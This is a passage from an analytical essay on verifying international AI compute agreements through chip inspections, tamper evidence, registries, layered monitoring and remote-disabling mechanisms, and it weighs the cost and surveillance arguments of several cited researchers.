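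The same case shows how easily $q$ can fall. Prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check credentials in advance. Asking a chip for a signature would expose a dummy but not a genuine GPU with a working key and an altered usage meter, so inspectors also have to examine the hardware and its seals.

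The inspection scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* relies on most hardware attacks damaging a chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide, but learning attacks can leave no damage. A modelling attack only requires sending challenges and reading the replies, and measuring a chip's power use need not mark the silicon. The owner can then copy the chip's identity without altering the chip. For that attack $q$ is zero, so no sample is large enough to detect it by looking for damage. An inspector could still discover that the chip is missing, or that its firmware differs from what it reports. A seal helps if the owner has to break it to take the measurements, so it must protect the places where someone could attach instruments as well as the chip itself.

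### Whether detection is enough

Ansari argues that tamper evidence backed by inspections is the right standard. He sorts adversaries by ability, whereas the CNAS contexts concern how much adversaries will spend and whether they fear discovery. Commercial firms would mostly exploit weak firmware or disguise their workloads, which techniques such as secure boot can in principle prevent. Well-funded groups outside government could also measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Governments could edit individual circuits, but Ansari thinks that doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive even for them. The hardware would then have to make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two groups and ensure that a government's attack leaves evidence.

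Nuclear inspections are a precedent for verification without perfect hardware. The IAEA combines records of nuclear material with site visits, cameras and satellite images, and doesn't need containers that no government could open. Demanding perfect hardware would also delay any system by years, while developers kept buying chips without the new protections.

The sampling calculation supports Ansari where cheating requires many altered chips. The evidence on cost is weaker, because although editing circuits one by one probably does scale badly, WireTap shows that some physical attacks are quick to repeat. Ansari also doubts that Petrie's small licensing blocks have room for protection against power measurements, but they don't seem to need it because they hold no private key. The doubt is reasonable for protection against voltage disturbances, which would also need space, because such disturbances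 might make a block accept a false licence.

Inspections also miss anything undeclared. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began using a much broader range of information about each state. A chip registry would likewise miss chips that were never registered.

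Other researchers want far more evidence before states rely on chips for their security. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that, until research makes substantial progress, states could circumvent both on-chip checks and monitoring devices attached to chips. A state that keeps a treaty while its rival secretly breaks it could end up at a lasting disadvantage, so one missed violation may do much more harm than a missed shipment of smuggled GPUs. Published attacks are also a poor guide to what a government laboratory can do.

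Governments may be able to insert a backdoor during design or manufacture instead of attacking finished chips. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states because the backdoor would spread through a whole production run. Like using a leaked shared secret, exploiting it takes no extra effort to repeat. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one in every thousand finished devices, which would give a 63% chance of sampling at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. If every chip had the backdoor, any sample would include it, but inspectors might not recognise it, particularly if it was part of the approved design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests that international inspectors may need to evaluate the design as well as check random chips against it. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*,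 conclude that no single technique gives enough protection.

This is a convincing case against relying on today's chips to enforce a treaty between rivals. Tamper evidence doesn't deter a state that no longer minds being caught, and the alternative, hardware that disables itself, has not been tested at this scale. It is a much weaker case against using chips to look for smugglers, because a check that detects only half of the diverted chips still gives investigators leads.

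Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification and do not propose waiting for perfect chips. The layers are security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need relatively little preparation. If three independent layers each missed half of all violations, together they would miss one in eight. This calculation would not hold if the layers shared a supplier or a design flaw, because they might all fail at once.

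### When the check itself is the danger

Some objections to these mechanisms apply even if they work. A circuit that lets a regulator stop a chip could let somebody else stop it too. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state might plant a flaw that shuts down a rival's accelerators on a signal, or one that introduces small errors to slow the rival's research. They compare the second to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling even without such a flaw, because it would give the few countries that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, power over everyone else's chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that giving a regulator too much information and control could restrict innovation and personal freedom.

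The cost argument favours the critics on remote disabling, because if one key can authorise a shutdown of every chip, its theft endangers the whole fleet. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A thief would then need several keys, though a flaw in the disabling circuit might let an attacker bypass this requirement. A key that signs one chip's location is much less dangerous, because a thief could use it to falsify that chip's location but not to disable the chip.

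The risk of surveillance also varies with the use. A timed reply reveals roughly where a chip is and that it is running, but not what it is computing. Workload reports reveal more, and an inspector may get close to machines that hold a company's most valuable models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests removing sensitive parts such as storage, then moving the chips sampled for inspection to a neutral site. A regulator looking for smuggled chips doesn't need workload reports or the power to disable chips. A treaty that limited training would need evidence about workloads, and if it had to keep working after a member withdrew, it would also need a way to stop that member's chips.
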